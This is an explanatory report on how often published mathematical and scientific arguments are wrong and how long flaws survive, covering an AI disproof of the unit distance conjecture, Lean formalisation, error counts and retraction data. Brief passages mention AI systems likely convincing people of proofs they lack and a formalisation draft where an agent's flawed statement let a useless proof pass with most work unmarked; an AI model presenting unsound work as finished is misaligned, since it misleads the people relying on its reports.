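OpenAI announced on 20 May 2026 that an internal AI model had disproved the conjecture, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). The model proved that, for some fixed ε > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points in which at least n^(1+ε) pairs are exactly one unit apart.

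Nine mathematicians published a simplified proof, with individual comments, in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). In the version they work out in full, ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. At that size, n^ε reaches 2 only when n has about 5 × 10³⁶ digits, so nobody could have noticed the effect by testing small arrangements.

The construction generalises Erdős's grid. We can treat each grid point as a number a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Erdős stayed within this number system and used more and more primes to find sums of two squares. The model instead fixed the primes and used a sequence of ever larger number systems. Each contains many numbers exactly one unit from zero, and these supply the unit distances.

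### Why experts believed Erdős

Noga Alon thinks everyone in combinatorial geometry had considered the problem, but few seem to have tried to disprove the conjecture. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, points out that Erdős always believed the conjecture and that nobody had improved on his grid for decades. Most people therefore tried to prove it, although Erdős eventually offered $500 for a proof or disproof.

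Timothy Gowers had thought about the problem a little and says it never occurred to him to look for a counterexample. If the conjecture were true, no single distance would occur among many more than n of the roughly n²/2 pairs of points, so n points would always determine nearly n different distances. Larry Guth and Nets Katz had already proved almost exactly this weaker claim, so Gowers expected a proof of the conjecture to follow eventually. But a false claim can have true consequences, so their theorem was only weak evidence for the conjecture.

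Even someone who wanted to disprove it could easily have given up. Will Sawin explains that the natural approach is to choose one richer number system and take more and more points from it. Every such system gives the same rate of growth as Erdős's grid, so nothing suggested that changing the system could help.

Jacob Tsimerman tried to build a counterexample using number systems of limited size. He had thought of letting the size increase, but considered it a "very scary dynamic" that often leads nowhere. Few people met all four conditions that Bloom considers necessary for success: spending serious time on the problem, trying to disprove the conjecture, persisting with other number systems, and knowing an advanced part of number theory.

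Daniel Litt similarly suggests that people had become anchored to Erdős's belief and that the solution came from a field most of them did not know. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks that a group with the nine authors' expertise would have found a counterexample if it had looked for one, but that nobody had a reason to assemble such a group. Arul Shankar notes that most of the model's recorded reasoning consists of attempts to build a counterexample, whereas the experts preferred to try to prove the conjecture.

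All nine wrote after seeing the answer, and Litt, Shankar and Wood had little or no experience with the problem. Gowers and Tsimerman offer the best evidence, because they describe what they had thought and tried. Tsimerman also warns that it is always tempting to call a finished proof obvious.

### How long a false belief can last

The Jacobian conjecture lasted 87 years and the unit distance conjecture 80, longer than any of the flawed proofs collected earlier. These figures measure how long a false claim can go unrefuted. They are not survival times, because neither conjecture had an accepted proof in which a reader could find a mistake.

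A failed search for a counterexample is good evidence that none exists only if the search would probably have found one. Thousands of people may have thought about unit distances, but their failure to find a counterexample is weak evidence if nearly all of them were looking for a proof. The same is true of informal arguments, so we should ask how many people have seriously tried to refute one, rather than how many have read it.

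We also can't estimate from two famous disproofs how often long-standing conjectures are false. We can't use them to judge how reliable AI models are either, because, as Wood notes, they come without a record of all the times a model claimed a proof and was wrong. She expects that it will often be easier for AI systems to convince people they have a proof than to produce a correct one.

### What formalisation finds

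Formalisation offers some protection against convincing but faulty proofs. Someone rewrites the proof in an exact language, and a program such as Lean checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps, however familiar the step looks or famous the author is.

Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE*, used AI agents to formalise part of the proof of MIP\* = RE, a celebrated result in quantum computing. The result implies that a referee with limited computing power can question two very powerful provers, who share entangled particles but can't communicate with each other, to confirm that a program eventually stops. The proof relies on a test of whether the provers' answers come from a single polynomial. Lu and colleagues formalised the theorem that provers who nearly always pass this test must be using something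 close to a single polynomial.

A gap in the analysis of an earlier test had affected four later results, including the original proof of MIP\* = RE. Researchers replaced that test with a weaker one to rescue the theorem. Lu and colleagues checked the weaker test.

They finished in 63 days, with about 126,000 lines of Lean. Along the way they wrote 25 notes on places where their version and the published proof did not agree. Some of these turned out to be problems with their own version, but others were mistakes in the paper:

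- One step carried an error bound over unchanged, although the result it cited adds a further term.
- One formula had a coefficient of 40 where the correct value was 42.
- The theorem allowed a sampling number k to be zero, which the proof does not cover.
- A misprint gave the condition k ≥ md, but a later step needs k ≥ 400md, where m is the number of variables and d limits the degree in each.

The final error bound is still correct once k meets the stricter conditions. The mistakes had little effect because the published bound was looser than necessary, and Lu and colleagues later proved a tighter one. They report that Thomas Vidick has since used their work to complete a formal proof of all of MIP\* = RE.

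Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what the author intended. In one early draft, an agent had to construct certain objects close to a given measurement. The formal statement accidentally allowed an object from an unrelated space, so Lean accepted a proof that was useless for the next step. At one point only one proof was explicitly marked "unfinished", although 114 of the 283 target statements still needed work. A co-author of the original paper therefore helped to check the final theorem and its definitions by hand. People still have to judge whether the formal statements and definitions are right, but formalisation leaves them with far less to check.

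Enomoto (2026), in *An Equidistribution Conjecture for Quotient-Closed and Submodule-Closed Subcategories*, gives a direct comparison between formalisation and informal review by AI systems. The paper is about counting two families of algebraic structures, and AI models wrote the first drafts of most of its proofs. Several independent AI reviews missed gaps in the arguments for structures of sizes three and four. The gaps came to light on 1 August 2026, one day after Enomoto asked a model to formalise the paper, and the same model then repaired them.

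On 9 August, a comparison with the manuscript showed that two parts of the main theorem in the formal version still relied on extra assumptions that nobody had justified. Enomoto concludes that informal agreement between AI systems is "not a certificate of correctness". This is only one project, and some of the models that reviewed the manuscript had also written its proofs. Human or AI reviewers who share an author's habits may well miss the same errors.

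### Asking which routes are open

When an argument has stood for a long time, we can ask which of these routes its critics could have taken:

- Does anyone use the argument in enough detail to get into difficulty if it is wrong?
- Can we describe a counterexample clearly enough to recognise one?
- Is the text short and clear enough for a newcomer to check?
- Could a measurement show that one of the premises is false?
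- Are the terms exact enough for a computer to check the steps or search for exceptions?

We should then ask whether anyone has tried the available ways of finding a flaw. Anyone could have looked for a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture after 1946, but few people seriously did.

How we can find a hidden flaw depends on which part of the argument we doubt. A computer check would have found no error in Kelvin's calculation, because his mistake was in what he assumed about the Earth. A computer could confirm that the premises of Mackie's argument from evil contradict each other, but not that a good being always eliminates evil as far as it can. No measurement could settle that premise either, so critics had to rely on careful reading and imagined cases.

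When there are few ways to find an argument's flaws, we learn less from the fact that nobody has refuted it, though that alone doesn't make the argument more likely to be wrong. This matters for informal AI risk arguments, whose terms are rarely exact enough for a computer to check. When careful reading is the only way to find flaws, an argument can still earn some trust if capable people who would like it to be wrong have read it closely and published what they found.

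## Estimating how often published arguments are wrong

About a third of the papers in the best available count contained a serious error, and about one in eight stated a false result. That count covers only 84 mathematics papers, all reviewed by one man, so it is a rough guide at best. Other counts range from 1% to 99%, mostly because people count different things as errors.

### Why a list of errors gives no rate

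Bernstein's list of proof errors has more than twenty entries, but it can't be used to calculate an error rate because it doesn't record how many proofs people checked and found sound. Other collections of failures have the same limitation.

The newest entry, from October 2026, is a set of counterexamples by the company Axiom Math to more than 30 published claims about the classification of finite simple groups. We can't calculate an error rate from this without knowing how many claims the company tested. In another entry, Alonso Castillo-Ramirez reported an error in a 2023 paper and alluded to errors in four others out of "a few dozen". If that means 36 papers, the rate is 11%, but it also depends on how he chose the papers and how closely he read them.

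Counting published corrections is one way to estimate how often papers are wrong, but it misses most errors. Lamport (2022), in *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers*, could find only one earlier paper with relevant data, Joseph Grcar's 2013 study of how many papers had corrections published. Grcar said that few errors come to light that way.

Medicine has similar figures. HealthDay reports that *Errata in Medical Publications* (Hauptman, Armbrecht and colleagues, 2014) found corrections to 557 articles in 20 journals over 18 months, or 4.2 for every 100 published. About a quarter of the corrected articles had an error that changed the interpretation of the data, so roughly one article in 100 had a published correction of a major error. The correction rate was strongly associated with a journal's impact factor, which measures how often other papers cite it. The rate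 probably depends more on how many people read a journal and how readily it prints corrections than on how careless its authors are.

Many known errors never lead to a correction. In *Reliable Research Literature*, Cain (2007) complained that some good mathematics journals do nothing about serious errors, or even obstruct corrections. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described four substantive errors in his papers in a single blog post, *More Wrong Things I Said in Papers*, partly because, he explained, this was easier than submitting separate corrections to journals. *Computer-assisted Proof Under Audit* (2026) lists errors in one preprint, some of them only typos, that all remained in the refereed version published in October 2025. That version still had no linked correction in August 2026.

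### Bergman's reviews

George Bergman, an algebraist at Berkeley, reviewed 84 papers for *Mathematical Reviews*. According to Lamport, a computer scientist, Bergman was one of the few reviewers who read the papers carefully. Lamport went through the reviews and counted a paper as having an error if a proof or result contained a false statement that the author believed. He tried to leave out typos and mistakes that were easy to correct.

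| | First 51 reviews | Other 33 reviews | All 84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with an error | 17 (33%) | 11 (33%) | 28 (33%) |
| Papers with an incorrect result | 8 (16%) | 3 (9%) | 11 (13%) |
| Incorrect results as a share of papers with an error | 47% | 27% | 39% |

These counts are small. Even if the papers were a random sample, standard 95% confidence intervals would run from 24% to 44% for the share of papers with an error, and from 24% to 58% for the share of flawed papers with an incorrect result.

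Bergman specialised in ring theory and all the papers were in his area of expertise, so they were not a random sample. Lamport knows of no reason to expect other fields to be very different, but that may only be because nobody has looked. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* quotes the mathematician Thomas Hales as saying that entire schools have sometimes become sloppy, including the Italian school of algebraic geometry. Bergman may also have missed errors, which would make the true rate higher.

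The papers were also not entirely independent. In the first 51 reviews, two of the eight papers with incorrect results went wrong because they relied on two other papers in which Bergman had found mistakes. Two of the papers without errors only corrected errors he had pointed out in earlier reviews. Excluding these two corrections raises the error rate slightly, to 34%.

Lamport also had to judge what each author believed, since the same false statement could be a typo or a real mistake. He classified the first 51 reviews twice, about 25 years apart, and counted 17 errors both times, which he finds somewhat reassuring. But the second time he could not decide about one review, and he classified it as not an error so that the totals would match. Counting it as an error would have made the second total 18, so his judgement was still fairly stable, but somebody else might draw the line elsewhere.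 Lamport has invited others to classify the reviews independently.

These results are easy to exaggerate. For about ten years, Lamport said in talks that a third of published papers contained incorrect *theorems*. He apologised in *Errors in Proofs* (2019) and explained that he should have said incorrect proofs or theorems. His original claim was about two and a half times too high.

A rate of one in three for peer-reviewed papers may be less surprising given that journal editors do not expect review to catch everything. Greiffenhagen interviewed 95 editors of mathematics journals and found that they value peer review and think it "adds a bit of certainty" but does not guarantee correctness.

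### Fifty theorems from the *Annals of Mathematics*

In a recent sample of theorems from the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, 14% were false as written. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) took the main results of 50 papers from 2020 to mid-2026 and rewrote them by hand for Lean, a proof-checking program. They reviewed their versions, then had AI models search for remaining differences from the papers.

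The models found nothing mathematically significant in 32 cases. In 11, Browning and colleagues had made a mistake in their own version, and in the other seven, the paper had left out an assumption the theorem needs. Browning and colleagues had themselves already found slips in two more papers, including one where "least" should have been "greatest".

Most of the missing assumptions were trivial. One theorem omits the condition that a set is not empty. Another, about random polynomials of degree *n*, is false when *n* is 2. A third gives a multiple of log ℓ as an upper limit for a positive probability, but the paper does not exclude ℓ = 1, which makes the limit zero. Experts would add these conditions automatically, so the errors probably misled nobody.

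This audit covered the theorem statements, not the correctness of the published proofs. The sample also favoured theorems that are easy to express in Lean. It included 36 of the 40 papers in the easiest group and none of the 74 in the two hardest groups. Browning and colleagues excluded retracted papers from the start, so some known failures could not appear.

By 2 October 2026, people had submitted computer-checked proofs for 40 of the 50 corrected statements. This is strong evidence that those 40 results are true, even if some of the original proofs have flaws. Nobody had shown that any of the other ten were false, so the lack of a submitted proof is not evidence against them.

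A small misprint can make a statement false. *FormaTheoria* (2026) describes using AI to formalise the literature on finite groups. One source required a number *t* to divide both (*p*ᵐ − 1)/*d* and *p*ᶠ − 1, but the division by *d* belonged in the second expression. The software found counterexamples to the printed version. It corrected most other problems automatically and recorded them only in its logs, so the project has no complete count of the errors it found.

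*Towards a Bridge Layer Between Bibliographic and Formalized Mathematical Knowledge* (2026) suggests marking each printed statement as equivalent to its formal version, refuted as literally stated, or unresolved. These records would give us a proper error rate for statements, because they would also include the statements that were found correct.

### Automated checks of thousands of papers

Language models can check far more papers than Bergman could. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in 2,500 papers from two leading AI conferences and a journal. They excluded matters of opinion, such as whether a result was important. The checker flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers, and an average of 4.7 per paper. In about 27% of papers, it flagged a mistake that might affect the results or mislead readers.

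Bianchi and colleagues then examined all 316 flags in 60 papers and confirmed that 263, or 83%, were real mistakes. They considered 86 of these substantive and the other 177 minor. In a typical minor mistake, a paper gave the number of steps in a procedure as 500 in the text and 1,000 in a table.

Other mistakes were serious. One paper described a method for turning a network of labelled points into a summary, and claimed that different networks always have different summaries if every step gives different outputs for different inputs. The reviewers refuted this with two tiny networks. Each has two unconnected points, labelled 0 and 2 in one network and 1 and 3 in the other. If a step swaps 0 with 1 and 2 with 3, and the summary collects the old and new labels without recording their order, the first network gives 0, 2, 1 and 3, and the second gives 1, 3, 0 and 2. These are the same four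 numbers, so the summaries are identical.

To see how many mistakes the checker missed, Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers. It found 60% of them. If both percentages held for all 2,500 papers, the real number of mistakes per paper would be:

4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60 ≈ 6.5

This estimate is very rough. Bianchi and colleagues measured the 83% only in papers where the checker had flagged something substantive, and planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. The researchers also disagreed among themselves about which mistakes were substantive, and they advise caution with their counts of such mistakes.

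Automated counts also depend on the model and its instructions. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two older models on 145 verified errors. One, Pixtral-Large, found 14% to 18% of the errors, depending on the input, and 25% when the prompt was changed to tell it to verify what it read. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that models tend to confuse important errors with harmless typos, since either may involve only a couple of symbols.

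In *From Euler to Today*, Rivin (2025) scanned tens of thousands of mathematics preprints and reported error rates of 3.6% to 13.6%, depending on the field. This is weak evidence because his figures are inconsistent. He puts the total at over 37,000 papers in the abstract and over 65,000 in the conclusion, but the numbers in his table add up to about 49,000. He gives category theory an error rate of 6.1% in some places and 0% in others. For geometric topology, Rivin's earlier abstract reports errors in 6.5% of 13,209 papers, while the later table reports them in 3.6% of 446.

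Rivin's model made mistakes too. It flagged seven papers by the eighteenth-century mathematician Leonhard Euler, but four of the verdicts were "both wrong", meaning the model's own attempt had also failed. Rivin does not say how many of the flags a mathematician confirmed.

Leaving Rivin's scan aside, the counts look like this:

| Count | What qualifies | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Hauptman and colleagues, medicine | A published correction of a major error | about 1% |
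| Lamport, mathematics | An incorrect result | 13% |
| Browning and colleagues, mathematics | A main theorem that is false as written | 14% |
| Bianchi and colleagues, AI | A flag for a possibly substantive mistake | about 27% |
| Lamport, mathematics | A serious error in a proof or result | 33% |
| Bianchi and colleagues, AI | A flag for any objective mistake | 99% |

The two figures near 13% agree only by coincidence. Lamport counted results that were wrong, while Browning and colleagues mostly found results that were right apart from a forgotten condition. Lamport's 33% comes closest to measuring the share of published proofs with a flaw, but it probably includes some errors in steps that the main argument did not need.

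### How often the conclusion falls too

Gwern Branwen argues in *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* that "although the proofs are usually wrong, the results are usually right". He admits that his evidence is anecdotal. For example, Ralph Boas, who edited *Mathematical Reviews*, reportedly said that most of the new results in the papers it reviewed were true but perhaps half the proofs were wrong.

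When German mathematicians prepared David Hilbert's collected papers, they found many errors and hired Olga Taussky-Todd to correct them. The mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota says the work took her three years, and that she could fix every paper but one without major changes to the theorems. The exception was a supposed proof of the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets that can be neither proved nor refuted from the usual axioms.

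Recent corrections, too, often leave the main result intact. *Corrigendum to "Transitive permutation groups with trivial four point stabilizers"* (Hähndel, Möller and Waldecker, 2026) corrects three mistakes in Kay Magaard and Rebecca Waldecker's published classification of certain finite groups, but the classification itself did not have to change. Axiom Math found counterexamples to an assertion in a published proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, then proved the theorem another way. Aaronson says that none of his four errors affected the main messages of his papers.

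Lamport's figures support only part of Branwen's claim. Two-thirds of the papers had no reported error, so the proofs were not usually wrong. Bergman reported an incorrect result in only 13% of the papers, so the results were usually right. But 39% of the papers with errors had an incorrect result, which is far too many for us to assume that a result is correct when we know its proof is flawed.

The real share may be higher, because some of the other 61% may have stated results that nobody noticed were false, or that nobody could prove. Semyon Alesker, for example, retracted a theorem in 2007 that the *Annals* had published in 1999, and wrote that "we do not know if Theorem A is true".

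Lists of famous failures also suggest a higher share, though they probably include too many false theorems. Bernstein says that the theorems on Wikipedia's list of incomplete proofs often turned out to be false, as did most of the conclusions in the earlier table. Lamport's 39% is better evidence, because Bergman wrote his reviews before anyone knew which papers would become notorious.

The answer also depends on how literally we read a conclusion. All seven *Annals* theorems are false exactly as printed, but we have no reason to think any of them is false once we add the conditions their authors intended.

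### Why true results survive bad proofs

Mathematicians usually have reasons to believe a theorem besides its proof, and those reasons still count if the proof turns out to be wrong. In a comment that Branwen quotes, Terence Tao lists several kinds of evidence for an unproved claim. People may have verified important special cases or proved a similar statement in another setting. A bold claim may also have survived checks that could easily have refuted it.

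Isaac Newton solved a problem in probability twice, once by listing the possibilities and once by a more abstract argument, and got the same answer both times. The second argument was completely wrong, but readers didn't notice for more than 250 years. The answer was still right, because the list supported it independently.

Using a result also helps check it. Cook quotes the mathematician Doron Zeilberger, who thinks that most papers are "leaves in the web of knowledge" that nobody reads or uses to prove anything else. Cook adds that results people build on get more scrutiny and are more likely to be correct. If so, the results that mathematicians remember are more reliable than the average published result, which may explain why mathematicians are so confident that errors do little harm.

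Mathematicians' sense of what is true can be wrong even after decades of work. Fortune (2026) reported two recent examples, the disproofs of the unit distance and Jacobian conjectures.

### When nothing else supports the conclusion

Branwen contrasts mathematics with psychology, where bad methods usually lead to bad results. A researcher who tries many analyses and reports only the most impressive one may find an effect that does not exist. Better studies then tend to find a much smaller effect, or even one in the opposite direction. Casadevall and colleagues similarly note in *Sources of error in the retracted scientific literature* that several studies have found low reproducibility in published research. In these cases the faulty study was often the main reason to believe the effect.

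A simple formula shows why this matters. If a sound argument guarantees its conclusion, then:

chance the conclusion is true = chance the argument is sound + (chance it is flawed × chance the conclusion is true anyway)

If we use Lamport's figures and count a result as true unless Bergman reported it as incorrect, the formula gives 0.67 + (0.33 × 0.61), or about 87%. In a field where arguments are flawed just as often, but a conclusion has only a 10% chance of being true if its argument fails, the formula gives 0.67 + (0.33 × 0.10), or about 70%. The share of false conclusions is higher in the second field, at 30% rather than 13%, even though its arguments are no worse.

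The 10% is only an illustration, and the right number depends on how plausible the conclusion was to begin with. An informal argument will also support its conclusion less strongly than the formula suggests, because even a good one does not guarantee that its conclusion is true. We also don't know that informal arguments fail a third of the time, because nobody seems to have made a count like Lamport's for philosophy or for arguments about AI risk. Such a count would be difficult, because experts in those fields often disagree about whether an argument has failed.

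When we find a flaw in an informal argument, we therefore have to ask what other reasons support the conclusion, and whether the flaw affects them too. For example, Kelvin's estimates of the ages of the sun and the Earth shared a false premise, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked.

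## Estimating how long a flaw goes unnoticed

An argument that has gone unrefuted for thirty years is less likely to be flawed than one published yesterday, because critics will already have exposed some of the flawed arguments from thirty years ago. The size of this difference depends on how quickly people find flaws.

Of seven failed proofs described earlier, Kapranov and Voevodsky's stood for 7 years, Kempe's and Tait's for 11 each, Grunwald's for 15, Dehn's for 19, Gödel's for 51 and Dulac's for 58. The median is 15 years. Gödel's 51 years run to Goldfarb's refutation in 1984. Counting only to Aanderaa's discovery of the gap would make it about 32, but the median would still be 15.

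### Why fifteen years is a poor estimate

Seven cases would be too few to estimate the median precisely even if they were a random sample. Each would have an even chance of falling above or below the true median, so the chance of all seven falling on the same side would be 1 in 64. We could then be about 98% sure only that the true median lies between 7 and 58 years.

Nobody drew them at random, though. The list leaves out errors that colleagues caught quickly, which makes the median too long.

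The list also leaves out flaws that nobody has found yet, which makes the median too short. Suppose people find flaws at a steady rate and take 15 years to find half of them. In papers published 15 years ago, half the flaws will still be unknown. The median survival time of the known ones will be only about 6 years, because that is how long it took to find a quarter of all the flaws. For papers published 60 years ago, the median will be about 14 years, close to the true 15.

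Statisticians call this problem truncation, and it can completely change the answer. *Human life is unlimited* (2017) uses records of people who lived past 110 to argue that human lifespan has no fixed limit. The data from Japan and France supported this conclusion only after a correction for truncation.

Six of the seven proofs appeared before 1934, so truncation has probably not distorted their survival times much, unless many flaws last for centuries. Kapranov and Voevodsky published the seventh in 1991, so its survival time could not yet have reached 51 years even if nobody had noticed the flaw.

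The fame of these cases could bias the median in either direction. An error that lasted half a century makes a better story than one that lasted three years, so people who collect these cases tend to choose errors that lasted longer. But famous proofs attract more readers, who probably find flaws sooner than the few readers of an obscure paper would.

Adding a few more cases changes the median a lot. Including the other four failed proofs from the earlier table, by Roos, Baker, Ilyashenko and Rogaway, raises it to 19 years. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* mentions Josip Plemelj, who published a solution to one of Hilbert's problems in 1908. He died in 1967 still believing it was correct, and Andrei Bolibruch found a counterexample in 1989. If we also add Plemelj's 81 years and the more than 250 years that Newton's faulty probability argument misled readers, the median rises to 30 years.

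### The survival curve

We also can't tell from a median whether flaws become harder to find as an argument ages. For that we need the detection rate and the survival curve. The detection rate is the chance per year that somebody finds a flaw that nobody has noticed yet. The survival curve, S(t), is the share of flaws still unnoticed t years after publication. It starts at 1 and falls as people find flaws.

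The simplest assumption is that the detection rate never changes. If people find half of the remaining flaws every 15 years, then:

S(t) = (1/2)^(t/15)

S is then 1/2 after 15 years, 1/4 after 30 and 1/8 after 45, and the detection rate is about 4.5% a year. Survival past age 110 seems to follow a curve of this shape, according to *Human life is unlimited*. People of that age die at a high rate, but the rate does not seem to rise further with age.

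There is a little evidence for a constant rate in mathematics. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* reports a preliminary observation that an open conjecture has roughly the same chance of being settled each year. But settling a conjecture is a different task from noticing a flaw. The number of mathematicians has also grown enormously, so a constant yearly rate would mean each mathematician's chance of settling a given conjecture has fallen.

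A falling detection rate seems more plausible for flaws because people find the easy ones first. Suppose half of all flaws are easy and half are hard, and people find half of the remaining easy ones every 5 years and half of the remaining hard ones every 50. The overall detection rate starts at about 7% a year, then falls to 3% after 15 years and below 2% after 30. It falls because most of the remaining flaws are hard, even though readers are as careful as before.

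An extreme version of this pattern is Lindy's law, which says that the longer something has lasted, the longer we should expect it to go on lasting. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signs of alien technology might last, expresses it as an equation:

expected further life = a × current age

where a is a positive constant. If unnoticed flaws obeyed this law, their detection rate would halve every time their age doubled. Nobody seems to have tested whether they do.

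### The chance that an unrefuted argument is flawed

Suppose 300 arguments appear in the same year and 100 of them are flawed. Lamport found the same share, a third, when he classified Bergman's reviews of mathematics papers. If critics refute half of the remaining flawed arguments every 15 years, then after 15 years 250 arguments remain, of which 50, or 20%, are flawed. After 30 years, 225 remain, of which 25, or 11%, are flawed.

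The general formula is:

chance that an unrefuted argument is flawed = pS(t) / (pS(t) + 1 − p)

Here p is the chance that the argument is flawed, before considering that it has gone unrefuted. The numerator is the share of all arguments that are flawed but unrefuted, and the denominator adds the share that are sound. With p = 1/3 and S = 1/2, the result is (1/6) / (1/6 + 2/3) = 1/5.

The formula assumes that critics never wrongly reject a sound argument. They sometimes do, as they did with Heegner's, but such mistakes would have to be very common to make much difference. If critics wrongly rejected a tenth of the sound arguments in the example, the 20% would rise only to 22%.

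The starting value p matters more. In a field where two-thirds of new arguments are flawed, an argument that has survived for 15 years still has a 50% chance of being flawed. After 30 years the chance has only fallen to one in three, the same as for a new mathematics paper.

### Flaws beyond anyone's reach

Some flaws cannot be found with the knowledge and methods of the time, although we have so far assumed that somebody will eventually find every flaw. Kelvin's critics in 1862 could not have shown that the sun has a source of energy other than gravity, however carefully they read his calculation.

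Suppose that 30 of the 100 flaws are like this, and that critics find half of the others every 15 years. The survival curve is then:

S(t) = 0.3 + 0.7 × (1/2)^(t/15)

After 15 years, 65 of the 265 unrefuted arguments are flawed, so each has a 24.5% chance of being flawed. After 30 years the chance is about 19%. It never falls below 13%, because 30 flawed arguments will always remain alongside the 200 sound ones.

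The following table compares the three survival curves, with p = 1/3 each time.

| Years without a refutation | All flaws equally easy to find | Half easy, half hard | 30% beyond reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 15 | 20.0% | 19.0% | 24.5% |
| 30 | 11.1% | 14.4% | 19.2% |
| 60 | 3.0% | 9.8% | 14.7% |
| No limit | 0% | 0% | 13.0% |

The curves give similar figures at 15 years, but at 60 years the highest is nearly five times the lowest. We therefore can't learn much from data on young arguments about how far to trust old ones.

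For an old argument, the share of flaws that critics can never find (the floor) matters more than the median survival time. If critics could eventually find every flaw but took 30 years rather than 15 to find half of them, we would only have to wait twice as long for the same reassurance. This slower rate leaves more doubt than a 30% floor for about the first 37 years. After that the floor leaves more doubt, and the chance that the argument is flawed never falls below 13%. That limit would be about 5% with a floor of 10%, and 20% with a floor of 50%.

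Unfortunately, the median is the easier of the two to estimate. The 30% is only an illustration, and a list of known errors can't provide a real figure because it includes only flaws that somebody has found. A new method of checking could help. Suppose a computer checked a random sample of widely read, unrefuted proofs from the 1960s and found flaws in 10%. If a third of all proofs from that time were originally flawed, human readers had missed about 22% of the flaws. The share that humans could never find would then be at most 22%, leaving aside any flaws that the computer also missed.

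The floor can also change, because new evidence or a new method can make a flaw detectable. An argument's earlier survival is no evidence against such a flaw, so for that flaw we should start counting from the date the evidence or method became available. The floor is probably higher when critics have few ways to find a mistake in the argument.

### Counting careful readings instead of years

Flaws come to light because people look for them, so an argument that sits unread for thirty years has passed no test. A better measure of scrutiny is the number of careful readings, in which someone works through every step, tries to refute the conclusion, or uses the argument in enough detail to get into difficulty if it is wrong. If each reading has a chance r of exposing a flaw, then after n independent readings:

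S = (1 − r)^n

If r is 10%, readers find about half of all flaws within seven readings, whether those readings are spread over two years or sixty.

Suppose two arguments are both 30 years old, but one has had 40 careful readings and the other has had three. With r at 10% and p at 1/3, the first has under a 1% chance of being flawed and the second has about a 27% chance. Going by age alone, we would have put both at 11%.

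Even a couple of readers can be enough to expose a flaw. Robert Carmichael thought he had proved a conjecture about whole numbers, and he included the proof in his 1914 textbook. According to *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, he realised that the proof was wrong only after two readers questioned it, and the conjecture is still open.

Readings are rarely independent, however. People with the same training tend to approve the same familiar steps, so ten readings by members of one school might be worth only two or three by people with different backgrounds. The mathematician Vaughan Jones compared theorems to computer programs in an essay that *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* reprints. A program may work on every input tried so far, but we still expect new inputs to reveal more bugs. Running it again on the old inputs would teach us nothing. If a flaw is invisible to everyone trained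 in a certain way, r is zero for all of them, and the flaw is beyond their reach however many of them read the argument.

Nobody records careful readings of an argument, but we could count them roughly. We could start with the times someone taught the argument, wrote a fuller account of it, extended it step by step or formalised it, because such work forces a person through the details. We could then add published criticisms, and ask a sample of the people who cite the argument whether they checked it.

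Citations are a poor substitute. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) found that Wikipedia editors were slower to correct references to retracted papers that researchers had cited often. Signs of human attention were associated with faster correction.

Estimating r is harder. One way is to plant errors in proofs and see how many readers find, as Bianchi and colleagues did with their AI checker. Another is to have two readers check the same papers separately. Suppose the first finds ten errors, the second finds eight, and four are on both lists. The second reader found 40% of the first reader's errors. If those eight errors are also 40% of the total, there are about 20. Together the readers found 14 different errors, so about six are still unnoticed. This estimate will be too low if both readers tend to notice the same easy errors.

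Separate discoveries of the same flaw also help show how hard it was to find. Heawood and de la Vallée Poussin found Kempe's mistake within six years of each other, and Hermann and Bell each found von Neumann's. A capable person who looked closely could probably have seen these flaws without much difficulty, so they lasted mainly because few people looked.

### Time to retraction in science

Science has far better records of a related event, retraction, in which a journal formally warns readers not to rely on a paper. In *Slaying the Undead*, Joëts and Mignon (2025) studied 25,480 retracted research articles and found a median of 640 days between publication and retraction. A quarter of the retractions took less than 285 days and a quarter took more than 1,387. The longest took 81 years.

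A constant rate describes most of these papers reasonably well but fails badly for the few that lasted longest. With a constant rate and a median of 640 days, a quarter of the retractions would take less than 266 days and a quarter would take more than 1,280, which is close to what happened. But a paper would have less than one chance in a trillion of lasting 81 years.

*The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries* (Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent large study. It covers over 107 million works published between 1992 and 2021, of which journals had retracted about 31,000. The median time to retraction was about 21 years for papers from 1992 and about two years for papers from the last decade of the study.

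Venturini and colleagues take this as a sign that people now detect problems faster. That may be true, but truncation exaggerates the change. Their data come from October 2025, so a retracted paper from 2015 could not have taken more than about ten years to be retracted. They left out papers published after 2021 to reduce this problem, and they acknowledge that journals may still retract more papers from 2018 to 2021. The median of 21 years for 1992 is misleading too. About half of those retractions came after 2013, when journals were retracting many more papers than before, so the long delay partly reflects how rarely journals retracted anything in the 1990s.

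Earlier reports of faster retraction had the same weakness. In 2013 The Scientist covered a study in which the average time to retraction fell from 49.82 months before 2002 to 23.82 months afterwards. The researchers warned that people might not yet have recognised recent papers that needed retracting. In rheumatology the time has hardly changed. *Retractions in Rheumatology* gives medians of 21 months for 2000–2009, 16 for 2010–2019 and 17 for 2020–2023.

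Even when measured accurately, time to retraction is not survival time, because many retractions have little to do with flawed reasoning. *Retractions of publications on central nervous system tumors* attributed 469 of the 582 retractions it classified to misconduct and only 15 to error. A paper with plagiarised text may contain a good argument. A paper with invented data does rest on a false premise, but its author knew that and tried to hide it, so the delay before retraction measures how long it took to detect the fraud.

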